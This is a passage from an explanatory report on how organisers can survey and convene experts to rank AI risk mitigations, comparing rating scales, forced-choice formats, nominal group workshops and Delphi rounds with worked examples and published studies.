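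The more specific statements support that reading. Experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system is unacceptably risky (1.20). They agreed less strongly with using it to select systems for closer examination (0.68), and here private sector experts averaged -0.17, compared with 0.79 for everyone else. The published averages fit groups of just 12 and 33 people, so this gap is less certain than the size of the panel implies. For policymakers, the results suggest that compute might serve as a first filter and that companies are the ones to consult about it.

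The contrast between the two surveys has limits. The compute statement had a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, of 0.97. About a dozen of the 50 statements from 2023 had a higher one, up to 1.17 for the statement on jumps in capability. But experts did not, on average, reject any statement in the earlier survey, and supporters outnumbered opponents by at least three to one on every practice. The earlier survey also had no comments to explain the disagreement.

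### Making experts choose

Rival statements work when the measures are alternatives, but most mitigations can be combined. For example, a company can commission audits and also report incidents. To find out which mitigations the experts would put first, the organiser has to ask a **forced-choice** question, which makes them trade items off against each other.

The simplest version asks experts to pick their top ten measures. This is quick even with a long list, and a later survey of 76 experts on 27 measures used it. The answers don't show how an expert would rank the ten she picked or the measures she left out.

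Dividing 100 points among the measures also records how strongly an expert prefers one to another. The task gets hard with many items, because every point given to one must come from the others. *An empirical test of six stated importance measures* (Chrzan and Golovashkina, 2006) cites a warning that the method may not work well with more than ten items. Netzer and Srinivasan, in *Adaptive Self Explication*, address this by having people rank the items first and then divide points between only some pairs.

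In **paired comparison**, experts see two measures at a time and pick one. Each question is easy, but 30 measures make 435 pairs.

**Best-worst scaling** needs fewer questions. Experts see a handful of measures, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. An expert who picks A as best and D as worst prefers A to the other three, and prefers B and C to D. Her two answers settle every pair except B against C, which is five of the six. A measure's score is usually the share of its appearances in which experts chose it as best, minus the share in which they chose it as worst. According to *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017), the method needs between one and a half and two times as many sets of four as there are items. For 30 measures that means 45 to 60 sets, which the organiser can divide among the panel.

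A made-up example shows how the formats differ. Five experts all "strongly agree" with four measures, so each measure averages 5.0 on a five-point agreement scale. The organiser then asks each expert to divide 100 points among the measures. In this simplified example, each expert's answers in the other formats follow the same order of preference as her points.

| Measure | Points from the five experts | Average points | Times in an expert's top two | Best minus worst | Pairwise choices won, out of 15 |
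| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third-party audit | 70, 60, 10, 10, 15 | 33 | 2 | -0.2 | 6 |
| Incident reporting | 15, 20, 40, 40, 35 | 30 | 5 | 0.6 | 13 |
| Staged release | 10, 15, 30, 20, 30 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Paying outsiders who find flaws | 5, 5, 20, 30, 20 | 16 | 1 | -0.4 | 4 |

For example, two of the five experts chose the audit as best and three chose it as worst, so its best-worst score is 2/5 - 3/5 = -0.2. In the last column, five experts compare each measure with three others, which makes 15 choices per measure.

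All four formats break the tie, but they produce different winners. The audit comes first on points because two enthusiasts gave it more than half of their points. The other formats count only the order of preference, and incident reporting comes first in all of them by a wide margin. If the organiser has room for two measures, the top two on points are the audit and incident reporting, while the top two under best-worst scaling and paired comparison are incident reporting and staged release. Points make sense if the strength of a preference should count and the organiser trusts experts not to exaggerate to push a favourite.

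Most evidence on how much forced choice improves on ratings comes from outside policy. Chrzan and Golovashkina had 1,284 American restaurant customers judge the importance of ten aspects of a meal, each using two of six methods chosen at random. On a five-point importance scale, 81% of all ratings were "very important" or higher, and about 8% of people gave every aspect the same rating. About 8% of those who divided 100 points gave ten to each aspect, so people can still avoid choosing when they divide points. No one gave a uniform answer with best-worst scaling.

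The formats also spread the items differently. Taste ranked first under every method, but it barely beat cleanliness on the rating scale, by 4.3 to 4.2, while best-worst scaling gave it more than twice the weight of cleanliness. The average scores from any two methods correlated at 0.87 or higher, so forced choice mainly widened the gaps between items. It changed the order only a little, with reasonable prices moving from fourth on the rating scale to second with best-worst scaling. Diners know what they want from a restaurant, so it is an open question whether these results would hold for experts judging unfamiliar mitigations.

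Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the consistency of best-worst scaling and a nine-point rating scale. They had online workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases are, and collected the same number of answers by each method. They then split each method's answers at random into halves and compared the two resulting rankings. The correlation between halves was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 30% as many answers, which is useful when the respondents are busy experts. The gap was much wider for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for the rating scale. Mitigations are also awkward to judge, though a panel's answers can be consistent and still be wrong.

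Forced choice loses some information that ratings keep. In the example, paying outsiders looks like a failure at -0.4, although all five experts strongly support it. A panel that thought all four measures useless could have produced the same scores. Forced choice also makes experts choose between measures even when some work best together, and it has no natural place for "I don't know". An expert who has never heard of a measure will probably pass over it, which looks the same as a low opinion. It therefore seems best to ask first for ratings, with the extra options, to find out which measures the panel supports at all, and then for a top ten, to find out where it would start.

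### Misread items and unanswered objections

Better formats don't help if an expert misunderstands the item. The thresholds survey explained "future-proof" as regular updating, but Schuett, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people could also take it to mean robust to technological change. These readings are nearly opposite, because a threshold that is robust to change would not need regular updates. The average of 1.47 may include ratings from supporters of both. In the 2023 survey, the statements did not say when labs should adopt each practice, which someone would have asked about in a meeting. Some experts may have had the next year or two in mind, and others a time when AGI is close.

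Experts answering a survey also can't respond to each other's objections. One expert can write in a comment box that companies will game a compute threshold, but those who favour the threshold never see the comment. Repeated rounds with feedback address this but take more of everyone's time.

While the survey was still open, Schuett and colleagues invited the same 92 experts to an optional one-hour online workshop. Twenty-one attended, and the seven authors moderated and took notes. Participants discussed obstacles to best practices, including competitive pressure, antitrust law and the lack of suitable criteria for auditing a model. Of the 51 people who answered the survey, 50 supported third-party audits, but nobody asked them to rate audits again with the lack of criteria in mind.

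## Running a structured workshop

In a workshop, an expert who thinks companies will game a threshold can say so, and the people who favour it can reply. But a few confident speakers may take up most of the time. *Ideometrics*, an article on ways to generate and rank ideas, traces a well-known remedy to three American management scholars, Andre Delbecq, Andrew Van de Ven and David Gustafson. Around 1970 they designed the **nominal group technique**, so named because participants are a group in name only while they write and vote alone. They talk only between those two steps.

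### The nominal group technique

*How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) explains that a group usually works on one or two questions, which the organiser sends out in advance. For AI mitigations, a question might be "What should developers do before they release a highly capable model, to reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks?"

McMillan and colleagues found that published studies used groups of two to fourteen people, and they cite a recommended maximum of seven. *Nominal Group Technique* (Dunham, 1998), a guide based on the inventors' 1975 book, recommends tables of five to nine. An organiser with 20 experts therefore needs about three tables, each with its own facilitator.

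Participants first write down ideas silently, for five minutes in Dunham's script and up to twenty according to McMillan and colleagues. This gives everyone time to think and prevents the first speaker from setting the topic, since people tend to think about audits once somebody has proposed them aloud.

The facilitator then goes round the table, taking one idea from each person per turn, until nobody has any left. People may pass and come back in later, and nobody comments on the ideas yet. Taking one idea at a time stops a participant with fifteen ideas from presenting them all before anyone else has spoken. Hearing other people's ideas can prompt new ones, which participants add to their own sheets and offer on their next turn.

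Dunham tells the leader to record each idea in the participant's exact words. In *MycoKey Round Table Discussions of Future Directions in Research*, from a series of meetings about fungal toxins, a reporter instead summarized each idea in a word or phrase. Exact words seem safer for mitigations, since a one-word note like "audits" leaves out who does the auditing.

Next, the group goes through the list item by item, so that everyone knows what they will be voting on. Any participant may explain an item, and the person who proposed it doesn't have to defend it. The group can also merge duplicates if everyone agrees. *Ideometrics* limits this discussion to understanding the ideas, while Dunham's script also invites people to disagree and comment on importance. An organiser who wants to know why experts support or oppose a measure needs Dunham's version.

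For the vote, each person privately picks five items and gives five points to the most important, four to the next, and so on. In Dunham's procedure, participants write the items on index cards. They pick the most important of the five, then the least important of the remaining four, and keep alternating, presumably because extremes are easier to judge than the middle. The leader shuffles everyone's cards together before somebody reads out the points. Dunham also includes an optional round in which the group discusses the totals and votes again.

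Point totals alone can mislead. In a made-up group of seven, an audit that three people rank first and the others leave out gets 15 points, while incident reporting gets 14 if all seven rank it fourth. The organiser should therefore also report how many people chose each item.

The meeting lasts 90 minutes if every step takes the full time McMillan and colleagues allow. The table shows one way to divide the work.

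| Step | Time | Facilitator | Note-taker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent writing | 5 to 20 minutes | Reads out the question and stops conversations | Sets up a numbered list that everyone can see |
| Sharing in turn | Up to 30 minutes | Takes one idea per person and postpones debate | Writes down each idea in the speaker's words |
| Clarification | Up to 30 minutes | Gives every item some time, without steering | Records new wording, merged items, and reasons for and against |
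| Voting | Up to 10 minutes | Explains the points and collects the votes | Adds up the points and counts the voters for each item |

Real meetings often run longer. McMillan and colleagues mention one study that allowed two hours for one question and another that allowed half a day for two questions.

In Dunham's version, the leader offers ideas like any other participant. That seems unwise if the leader works for the organisation that will use the shortlist. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024), in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, mention two kinds of facilitator, a subject expert and an outsider whom the participants respect. An outsider probably has fewer favourites on the list but may not notice that two people mean different things by "audit", so a note-taker who knows the field could help.

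Private voting doesn't protect people while they are talking. Dunham's sample opening statement includes the line "there are no status differences between us in this particular meeting", but a junior employee still knows that her manager is across the table. McMillan and colleagues write that organisers usually deal with this by seating people of similar status together. They describe a study in which separate groups met first. The participants later ranked the combined results on their own, discussed them in mixed groups and ranked them again. In a workshop on AI mitigations, regulators and the companies they regulate could also start at separate tables.

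Organisers who already have a long list can start with it. *Development of a core outcome set for clinical trials*, a study about older people who take many medicines, used a list from an earlier Delphi study. Each participant typed comments on each item, and the organisers then showed all the comments on a shared screen without names. Each person spoke in turn, the group discussed the items, and then everyone voted yes or no anonymously and could explain a "no". In this format, an expert who doubts the value of audits can raise her objection anonymously.

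In 30 minutes of clarification, a group can spend a little over a minute on each item in a list of 25, but only 30 seconds on each in a list of 60. The *MycoKey* groups aimed for 15 to 25 responses per question. If the list is longer, the organiser can divide it among tables or first send out a survey to find the items worth discussing.

### What the organiser gets

A workshop produces more than scores. The made-up results below all come from a discussion of third-party audits.

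| Result | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A new item | "Governments should protect auditors from lawsuits if they report a dangerous model." |
| Merged items | "Publish audit reports" and "make auditors' findings public" become one item. Sharing the findings only with a regulator stays separate. |
| Clearer wording | "Full access" becomes "access to the model, its training records and the staff who built it". |
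| Reasons | One participant says that there are too few skilled auditors to meet demand. Another expects companies to pick the most lenient auditor. |
| Scores | 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, from seven people |

The scores are the weakest of these results because the group is small. If one of the seven people changes a rating from 1 to 5, the average rises by 0.57. The reasons participants give depend less on group size, because the organiser can check a claim that only one person makes, such as that there are too few skilled auditors.

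If an item is reworded after a survey, the organiser can't simply combine the survey ratings with those from the workshop, because the experts who answered the survey rated the old version.

### The AI Security Priorities workshop

*AI Security Priorities*, by researchers from Irregular and RAND, began with interviews. The researchers invited 30 experts and spoke to five for about an hour each: two from government, one from industry and two from nonprofit organisations. They took notes but made no recordings. Two researchers then looked for recurring ideas in the notes, and these ideas contributed to a preliminary list of 60 projects.

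The workshop had 14 unpaid participants, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They received the 60 projects and the scoring instructions beforehand. The organisers split them into small groups that mixed sectors and areas of expertise. Each group had a trained facilitator and a note-taker, who followed the same guide as those in the other groups. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

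The participants first suggested projects that were missing from the list. The researchers merged these suggestions with the original list, which left 68 projects. Working alone, each participant then rated the importance of the projects from 1 to 5 and could skip any of them. The small groups discussed their reasons only after these ratings. Seven other experts later estimated, in separate interviews, how much effort each project would take, which the team needed for its cost-effectiveness scores.

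The discussion could not change the importance scores because it came after the scoring, and the published method includes no second vote. If a participant realised during the discussion that she had misunderstood a project, her original rating still counted. The discussion could influence the sections that experts later wrote about each priority, but those experts also drew on their own knowledge and research.

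Scoring first has the advantage of bringing the ratings closer to 14 separate opinions, although the participants had already brainstormed together. A second vote would have kept this advantage and also shown which projects gained or lost support. RAND itself helped develop a method with two votes, the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, for medical decisions in the 1980s. Logullo and colleagues describe how 7 to 15 panellists each rate treatments on their own, see a summary of the ratings, discuss them and rate again. To save time with 68 projects, the organisers could have repeated the vote only for those that had divided the participants most.

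Irregular had a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells red teaming, model evaluations, security assessments and audits to AI companies and governments. The agenda's recommendations include specifications for red teaming and protocols for auditing AI companies, and according to the disclosure statement, such recommendations could expand Irregular's market. Two of the authors co-founded Irregular and own part of it. Its researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop, and reviewed the sections on individual priorities. Another author, Everett Smith, worked on the study while at RAND and co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for overseeing AI agents. The agenda's recommendations on AI agents could help that company too.

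RAND tried to limit the influence of these conflicts through peer review. The reviewers had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect, and they received the full disclosure statement before they started. RAND asked them whether anything in the method could systematically favour the authors with conflicts, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

A review like this can catch a loaded question or an unsupported recommendation. But it comes too late to change whom the organisers invited, and it is hard to tell from a finished list whether someone worded or merged projects to serve their own interests. The private ratings offer some protection because the participants set them, not Irregular, but the participants may also have had interests of their own. The team screened the experts who wrote the individual sections for conflicts of interest,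 but does not mention screening the participants who did the rating.

Some of the results do suit Irregular. Auditing protocols and red-teaming specifications scored second and third highest for cost-effectiveness. This doesn't prove bias, because the participants rated importance and seven other experts estimated effort. But the researchers themselves counted the existing work in each area, which also affected these scores. On importance alone, the top project was a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, which is a job for governments. The team could have reduced the risk of bias by asking someone without a stake to merge the projects, and could have let readers check for it by publishing the list from before and after the merge.

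### Deciding by open agreement

Some organisers don't collect individual scores. For the Singapore Consensus, a planning committee of eight researchers drafted a document combining research proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and more than a dozen other sources. The organisers sent the draft to everyone attending a conference on 26 April 2025, which drew more than 100 people from 11 countries. According to Tegmark and colleagues, the draft went through several rounds of revision in response to written and spoken comments, with the aim of setting out "points of broad consensus".

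The organisers repeated the process in May 2026, with a steering committee of 14 and participants from 13 countries. After a year of growing misuse and malfunctions, they gave society's resilience to AI failures its own main section. In 2025 it had been part of the section on controlling AI systems.

This process can involve far more people than a nominal group, and a text has room for definitions and conditions that a score leaves out. Tegmark and colleagues, for example, identify research that competing companies would have good reason to share, such as work on risk thresholds. But the first draft has a lot of influence, because participants can see and object to what the committee included, while a topic it left out stays out unless somebody notices. The process also doesn't produce a ranking, which a funder who can afford only three projects would need. The 2026 text describes some topics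 as especially urgent, but without votes or scores to support the choice.

A group can also agree on where to place an item on a chart. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a workshop at a start-up whose AI software supports training and other work in industry. Jarvers, the company's AI governance officer, extracted 14 requirements from the European Union's AI Act, including logging, human oversight and technical documentation. The company's products did not count as high-risk under the Act, but its managers wanted to prepare in case future products did. Eight members of staff, seven of them engineers or developers, met for 90 minutes, the most that management was willing to pay for.

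The eight staff worked in three groups that mixed seniority and expertise. Each group took two of six topics, listed what the company already did and suggested what else it could do. All eight staff then placed the 14 resulting strategies on a chart of impact against effort, discussing each one until they agreed on its position. The schedule allowed 20 minutes for this last stage, or about 85 seconds per strategy.

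The staff's ratings put strategies for transparency and human oversight in or near the chart's corner for quick wins, and put technical documentation, data governance and risk management among the strategies with high effort and low impact. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos noticed that the staff rated requirements highly if they helped users or developers, and low if they mainly served auditors and regulators. Eight regulators would probably have rated the strategies differently. If the company ever makes a high-risk product, it will have to meet the low-impact requirements too, so the chart can help it decide what to do first but not what to leave out.

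One clear strength of the workshop was that the people who set the priorities would also do the work. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos turned the results into a 12-month plan with the chief technology officer. Within eight weeks, two developers had set up a logging system, spending 32 hours on it in total. But because each group had studied only its own topics, some strategies overlapped or did not fit together. One participant also complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing", even though Jarvers had simplified the legal language beforehand.

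Jarvers led the session and had a professional stake in its success, so an outside researcher helped run it and took notes. Her template covered who drove the conversation, who stayed quiet, and whether people deferred to technical experts or managers. Other organisers could easily copy it.

### Warning signs in a published report

Readers of a shortlist can rarely watch the workshop that produced it, so they rely on the written report. Researchers often report consensus exercises poorly, according to *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, a guideline for reporting consensus methods in medicine. In their explanation of the guideline, Logullo and colleagues ask researchers to describe every step towards agreement, any changes to a standard method and the exact questions. Noticing a missing detail can help readers see what might have gone wrong, although the guideline isn't intended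 as a test of quality.

If one speaker dominated the meeting, the report may present that person's opinion as the view of the group. Readers have reason to be wary when a report omits how people voted or who led the discussion, or when the leader had authority over the others. If there were several tables, it helps to see each table's scores. If one table rates audits two points higher than other tables with a similar mix of people, a persuasive speaker may be the reason, but with five people at a table the difference could also be chance.

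Logullo and colleagues suggest that authors can publish transcripts so that readers can judge how the facilitator managed the discussion. Publishing transcripts would make some participants less frank and is hard to reconcile with the Chatham House Rule. A list of the arguments for and against each item, without names, gives readers some of the same information.

A report without any dissent is a typical sign of pressure to agree. Experts disagree about a lot in AI policy, so a whole group openly supporting a specific and costly measure should raise suspicion. Individual scores or a measure of their spread can show whether people really agreed. The standard deviations of the importance ratings in *AI Security Priorities* range from 0.50 to 1.34 on the five-point scale, so the participants clearly differed on some projects. The chart from the company workshop gives each strategy a single position,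 so readers can't tell whether all eight people agreed from the start or a few of them gave in.

Workshops also depend on who can attend. *Building Timely Consensus Among Diverse Stakeholders*, by Cetin-Sahin, Arsenault-Lapierre and colleagues, names missing stakeholder opinions as one of the main challenges of the nominal group technique. An unpaid meeting on a fixed date is easier for someone whose employer supports the project than for a freelance researcher in another time zone. A warning sign is a report that gives the number of participants but not the number of invitations. *AI Security Priorities* reports that five of 30 people accepted an interview and that seven of about 20 agreed to estimate effort, but it gives no such figure for the workshop. Some people who were unable to attend the workshop still contributed effort estimates, but they had no say in the importance scores.

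Undocumented merging is easiest to spot by counting. The *AI Security Priorities* list grew from 60 projects to 68. Participants may have proposed eight new projects that the researchers kept, or they may have proposed 30, of which the researchers merged 22 into other projects. The researchers later combined three related projects into a single priority on sharing information. Their description of the method lists "incident reporting" as one of the three, but a note under the table of the most cost-effective priorities lists "incident response" instead. The note is probably a mistake, since incident response has its own section in the agenda. A two-column list matching each original project to the item it became would have answered both questions.

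## Rating in rounds with feedback

A Delphi study lets experts answer each other's arguments without meeting. An expert in another time zone can take part, and a junior employee can dispute a claim without knowing that her manager made it. But a reply that takes seconds in a workshop may take weeks in a Delphi study, because it has to wait for the next questionnaire.

In 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND described an early use of the method. Over a series of questionnaires, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. Nobody could look up the answer, and the same is true of most questions about AI mitigations.

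### One mitigation through two rounds

In the first round, experts rate every item and write down their reasons. The reasons matter more than in a one-round survey because the other experts will read them.

The organiser then prepares feedback, which usually shows, for each item, how many experts chose each answer, the median (the middle rating when all are in order), the reader's own rating, and the comments without names. The organiser may have to edit comments that would still identify their authors. If there are too many comments to show in full, the organiser also has to summarise them, and experts can't be persuaded by arguments the summary leaves out.

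In the second round, experts see this feedback and rate the same items again. They can keep or change their ratings and reply to the comments.

In this made-up example, nine experts judge a law that would require third-party audits from next year. They rate how much it would reduce the likelihood of a major AI-assisted cyberattack in the next five years, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very greatly). In the first-round comments on this question, a cryptographer objects that attackers can use downloadable models from developers outside the law's reach. A researcher at an AI company writes that there are too few skilled auditors, while an auditor describes two firms that are training more.

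| Expert | Round 1 | Round 2 | Comment in round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor | 5 | 4 | "I hadn't considered downloadable models." |
| Civil servant | 5 | 4 | None |
| Security engineer | 4 | 3 | "The point about downloadable models is right. I would use one." |
| Law professor | 4 | 4 | None |
| Risk manager | 4 | 4 | None |
| Economist | 3 | 4 | None |
| Company researcher | 2 | 3 | "I didn't know that firms were training more auditors." |
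| Policy analyst | 2 | 3 | "Happy to go with the group." |
| Cryptographer | 1 | 1 | "Nobody has answered my objection." |

Six of the nine experts changed their ratings between rounds, and the number within one point of the median rose from six to eight, which looks like growing agreement. The median stayed at 4 and the average at 3.3, so a report that gave only these two figures would not show the changes.

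Only some of the change in ratings comes from the arguments. The auditor, the security engineer and the company researcher each cite something they learned from the comments. The civil servant, the economist and the policy analyst moved towards the median without giving a reason related to audits. If those three had kept their first ratings, the median would have fallen from 4 to 3. So the panel's best argument was lowering its estimate, but the three unexplained moves towards the median hid the effect.

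The direction of a change can help show whether a rater was persuaded or just conformed. The security engineer moved away from the median, which a wish to conform can't explain. The auditor moved towards it and gave a good reason, but people can find reasons for a move they already wanted to make. The civil servant's silence doesn't prove conformity either, since they may have found the cryptographer's objection convincing and not bothered to say so.

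An organiser can ask for a one-line reason whenever someone changes a rating, although the extra work may discourage people from changing it at all. The organiser can also show the comments first, collect new ratings, and only then show how the others voted. Seeing the panel's median then can't be the reason for any changes in the new ratings. Some of those changes may still be noise, because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question a month later.

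### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds. It lets experts know how much work they are agreeing to, and it prevents the organiser from adding rounds until the result looks right.

Some organisers stop when the panel meets a consensus criterion, a rule for when the panel counts as agreeing. Relying on this rule alone can be a bad idea because experts who disagree about values, or who have different evidence that they can't share, may never meet it, and every extra round gives the minority another reason to give in or leave. A stability rule avoids this problem by ending the study once few ratings change between rounds, whether or not the panel agrees. If the panel is still split after everyone has read everyone else's reasons, the organiser should report the split as a result.

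In the example, six of nine ratings changed, so they have not stabilized. A third round would also let someone answer the cryptographer.

### RAND's panel on laws and policies

The Delphi study by Romanosky and colleagues comes closest to directly testing the method on AI mitigations. Its 24 experts in AI technology and policy judged how desirable and feasible 11 categories of legal and policy measures were for reducing the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, including cyberattacks, misuse of AI for bioweapons and loss of human control. The study's three rounds took place online in January and February 2025, which is fast.

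Voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks ranked highest. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors ranked lowest. The panel judged most categories to be of uncertain desirability and feasibility.

Audits placed low in this study, whereas support for them was nearly unanimous in the survey by Schuett and colleagues. The panels and the questions were different. An expert can think that a company should commission an audit while doubting that Congress will ever require one, or that a compulsory audit would be any good. RAND's experts thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. The low position is therefore weak evidence that audits wouldn't work if a government required them.

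Whether feasibility should count depends on the reader. A state official who wants to act this year can reasonably concentrate on measures that need no federal law, as Romanosky and colleagues recommend. They suggest well-structured disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal action when they look for flaws in good faith. Someone campaigning for a federal law would be wrong to drop mandatory audits on this evidence, because they are trying to change what is feasible.

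By the end of the study, the experts had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. They may have learned about legal and political obstacles from colleagues who knew more about them, which is how the method is meant to work, or they may have drifted towards a sceptical majority. They may also have been reacting to the news, since Donald Trump took office in January 2025 and immediately revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. Events can change experts' minds during a study that runs for weeks, and the easiest way to find out whether they did is to ask the experts for their reasons.

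An "uncertain" rating is also hard to act on, because it can mean that all the panelists have mild doubts or that half are enthusiastic and half are opposed. RAND's summary of the results does not separate the two. If the panelists all have mild doubts, a funder might commission research on whether the measure works. If they are split, it would make sense to ask each side what evidence would change its mind.

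### 272 experts and two scenarios

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method on a much larger scale. It ranked risks, not individual mitigations. It did not ask which mitigations would work or should be implemented, or how tractable each risk was. It recommends a separate Delphi study of mitigations, and its method is still a useful model for one.

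The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. In the second and third, experts saw charts of how the panel had answered, along with the written reasons. An example screen from the third round has an AI-generated summary of the comments on AI systems that pursue their own goals, followed by a link to all 12 comments. The link is a sensible precaution because it lets experts check whether the summary oversimplifies an argument.

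In the published comments, experts argued with people they couldn't see. One complained that other panellists treated users as innocent victims of toxic content, arguing that most of it comes from users who prod the AI into producing it. Another was surprised that so few people considered arts and recreation highly exposed to toxic content, and linked to a news investigation of a company's chatbots. A third rejected the claim that developers are responsible for bias through their choice of training data, and compared them to knife makers, who can't prevent stabbings except by selling blunt knives.

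It is harder to tell how often such arguments changed anyone's rating. The paper's main text reports the final ratings but not how many changed between rounds, though someone could try to count the changes using the team's published data. The questionnaire also filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically, which saved a lot of work in a very long survey but made keeping a rating easier than changing it. An unchanged rating might mean that an expert had considered the other arguments and rejected them, or that she had moved on without considering them.

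Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. That is a good result for such a demanding study, but dropout can still create false agreement. In the made-up audit panel, eight of nine experts ended within one point of the median. If the cryptographer had dropped out after the first round, all eight remaining experts would have been within one point. An organiser can check for this by comparing the first-round ratings of those who left with those of the people who stayed.

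The team counted a panel as agreeing on who was vulnerable to a risk, or responsible for it, if at least 90% of ratings were within one point of the median and more than a set share were exactly on it. That share is 60% in the paper's description of its methods but 50% in the supplement, so an item with 55% of its ratings on the median would pass only under the supplement's version. In the audit example, the nine experts miss the 90% threshold by one person, but without the cryptographer, the other eight pass both versions of the rule.

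Panels reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of actor and risk with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable" (5 on the five-point scale), compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable" (3). The consensus rule may account for some of the difference. A median of 3 can occur with few ratings of 3, but a median of 5 requires at least half of the ratings to be 5, which already meets or nearly meets the rule's second condition.

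The researchers also distinguish factual disagreements from those that involve values. Better evidence could settle who is exposed to a risk, which is largely a question of fact, but it may not settle who should be responsible for the risk, which is partly a question of values. The same distinction applies to mitigations. Experts who disagree about whether auditors can find dangerous capabilities could run a trial with models that have known flaws, but the trial wouldn't resolve whether developers or taxpayers should pay for the audits.

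The table shows the panel's average probability of a catastrophe within five years for three of the 24 risks, under the study's two scenarios: business as usual (no additional AI-specific mitigations) and pragmatic mitigations. The study counted an outcome as a catastrophe if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
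| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 17% | 7% |

According to the study, the fact that these risks had some of the largest reductions doesn't necessarily mean that mitigations work best against them. Risks that start higher have more room to fall, and some mitigations may already be under way. Proportional reductions partly correct for the different starting points. The estimate for competition fell by more than half, and the other two fell by somewhat less than half.

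The team deliberately left experts to imagine the measures in the second scenario, because a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, might have influenced their answers without meaning much to them. That was reasonable for ranking risks, but a study of mitigations would need to name one measure in each scenario, so that the difference between the two estimates is the expected effect of that measure.

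The vagueness also limits what the study can contribute to policy debates. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page that presents the results, "experts point to three implications", one of which is that voluntary action by developers needs rules and enforcement. The panel did assign high responsibility to governments and regulators, and some members asked for regulation in their comments. But the experts never rated mandatory rules against voluntary ones. RAND's panel judged both and found voluntary standards more promising.

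The researchers also asked everyone to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. They did not ask for a full ranking because people in the pilot found it artificial to rank beyond the top few. Overreliance on AI came eighth by this measure but 20th for severity. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about but could choose any of the 24 as a concern, so the two lists differed in who answered as well as in what was asked. Someone planning a similar exercise for mitigations could have the same people answer both questions, which would make differences between the lists easier to interpret.

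### Rounds that look for disagreement

A policy Delphi is useful when the organiser wants to know what the options are and why people disagree about them. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used one to study the future of AI governance in Europe. They invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Of these, 22 answered the first questionnaire in spring 2024 and 19 answered the second. Only 12 people answered both, so there were 29 respondents in total.

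In the first questionnaire, respondents rated how likely and how desirable various developments were, with space to give reasons after every question. Asking both questions separates two opinions that a single rating would mix. For example, 86% of respondents thought strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade were desirable, but only 28% thought them likely. New ways for citizens to take part in AI governance also scored much higher for desirability than for likelihood.

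The second questionnaire was about more specific policies. In it, 84% of respondents considered giving enforcement authorities enough resources important for keeping regulation up to date as AI changes. Only half said the same about regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision before they have to comply fully with the law.

In the European panel's second round, 80% disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation, including technical standards and codes of practice. The American panel preferred voluntary standards, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because feasibility counted heavily in RAND's study, while the European question was about what the EU should do. The European panel also had only one member from industry in that round, so it probably underrepresented companies' objections to the alternatives.

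The comments were often more informative than the ratings. Respondents gave similar scores for how risky AI would be, but some were thinking of disinformation and the power of large companies, and others of advanced systems that escape human control. Two people who both answer 4 for such different reasons will want different mitigations. Several respondents also stressed the importance of citizen participation in their comments, yet it came last when respondents had to rank priorities. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that doubts about feasibility may explain this. Respondents found the ranking questions hard because many options seemed equally important, so the second questionnaire left them out.

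The established practice in a Delphi study is to show the panel its results and let people reconsider their answers. Ojanen and colleagues instead gave only general findings from the first round and then asked new questions, to keep the second questionnaire manageable and let new people join. These reasons are understandable, and the team did find many positions and arguments. But experts who disagreed with a first-round comment had little chance to answer it, so the study was closer to two related surveys than to an exchange.

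Readers could also easily take the label "high consensus" to mean that the panel had reached a firm view. The team used it when at least 80% of answers fell into two neighbouring categories. On whether governments would severely restrict large AI models for safety reasons, 41% answered "unlikely" and 41% were neutral, so the team recorded high consensus.

### A panel that could not agree on priorities

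In *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023) sought a consensus on which ethical problems of AI were most pressing and which mitigations should come first, but did not reach one. They approached 231 experts and ran three rounds between October 2019 and October 2020, which produced 41, 26 and 43 usable responses.

In the first round, experts named problems and possible remedies in their own words. The team then sent them a 14-page summary and listed 52 mitigations. In the second round, the experts rated these from 1 to 5 for desirability, feasibility and probability. In the third, they chose the three most important mitigations for immediate action from the 15 with the highest scores and explained how to carry them out.

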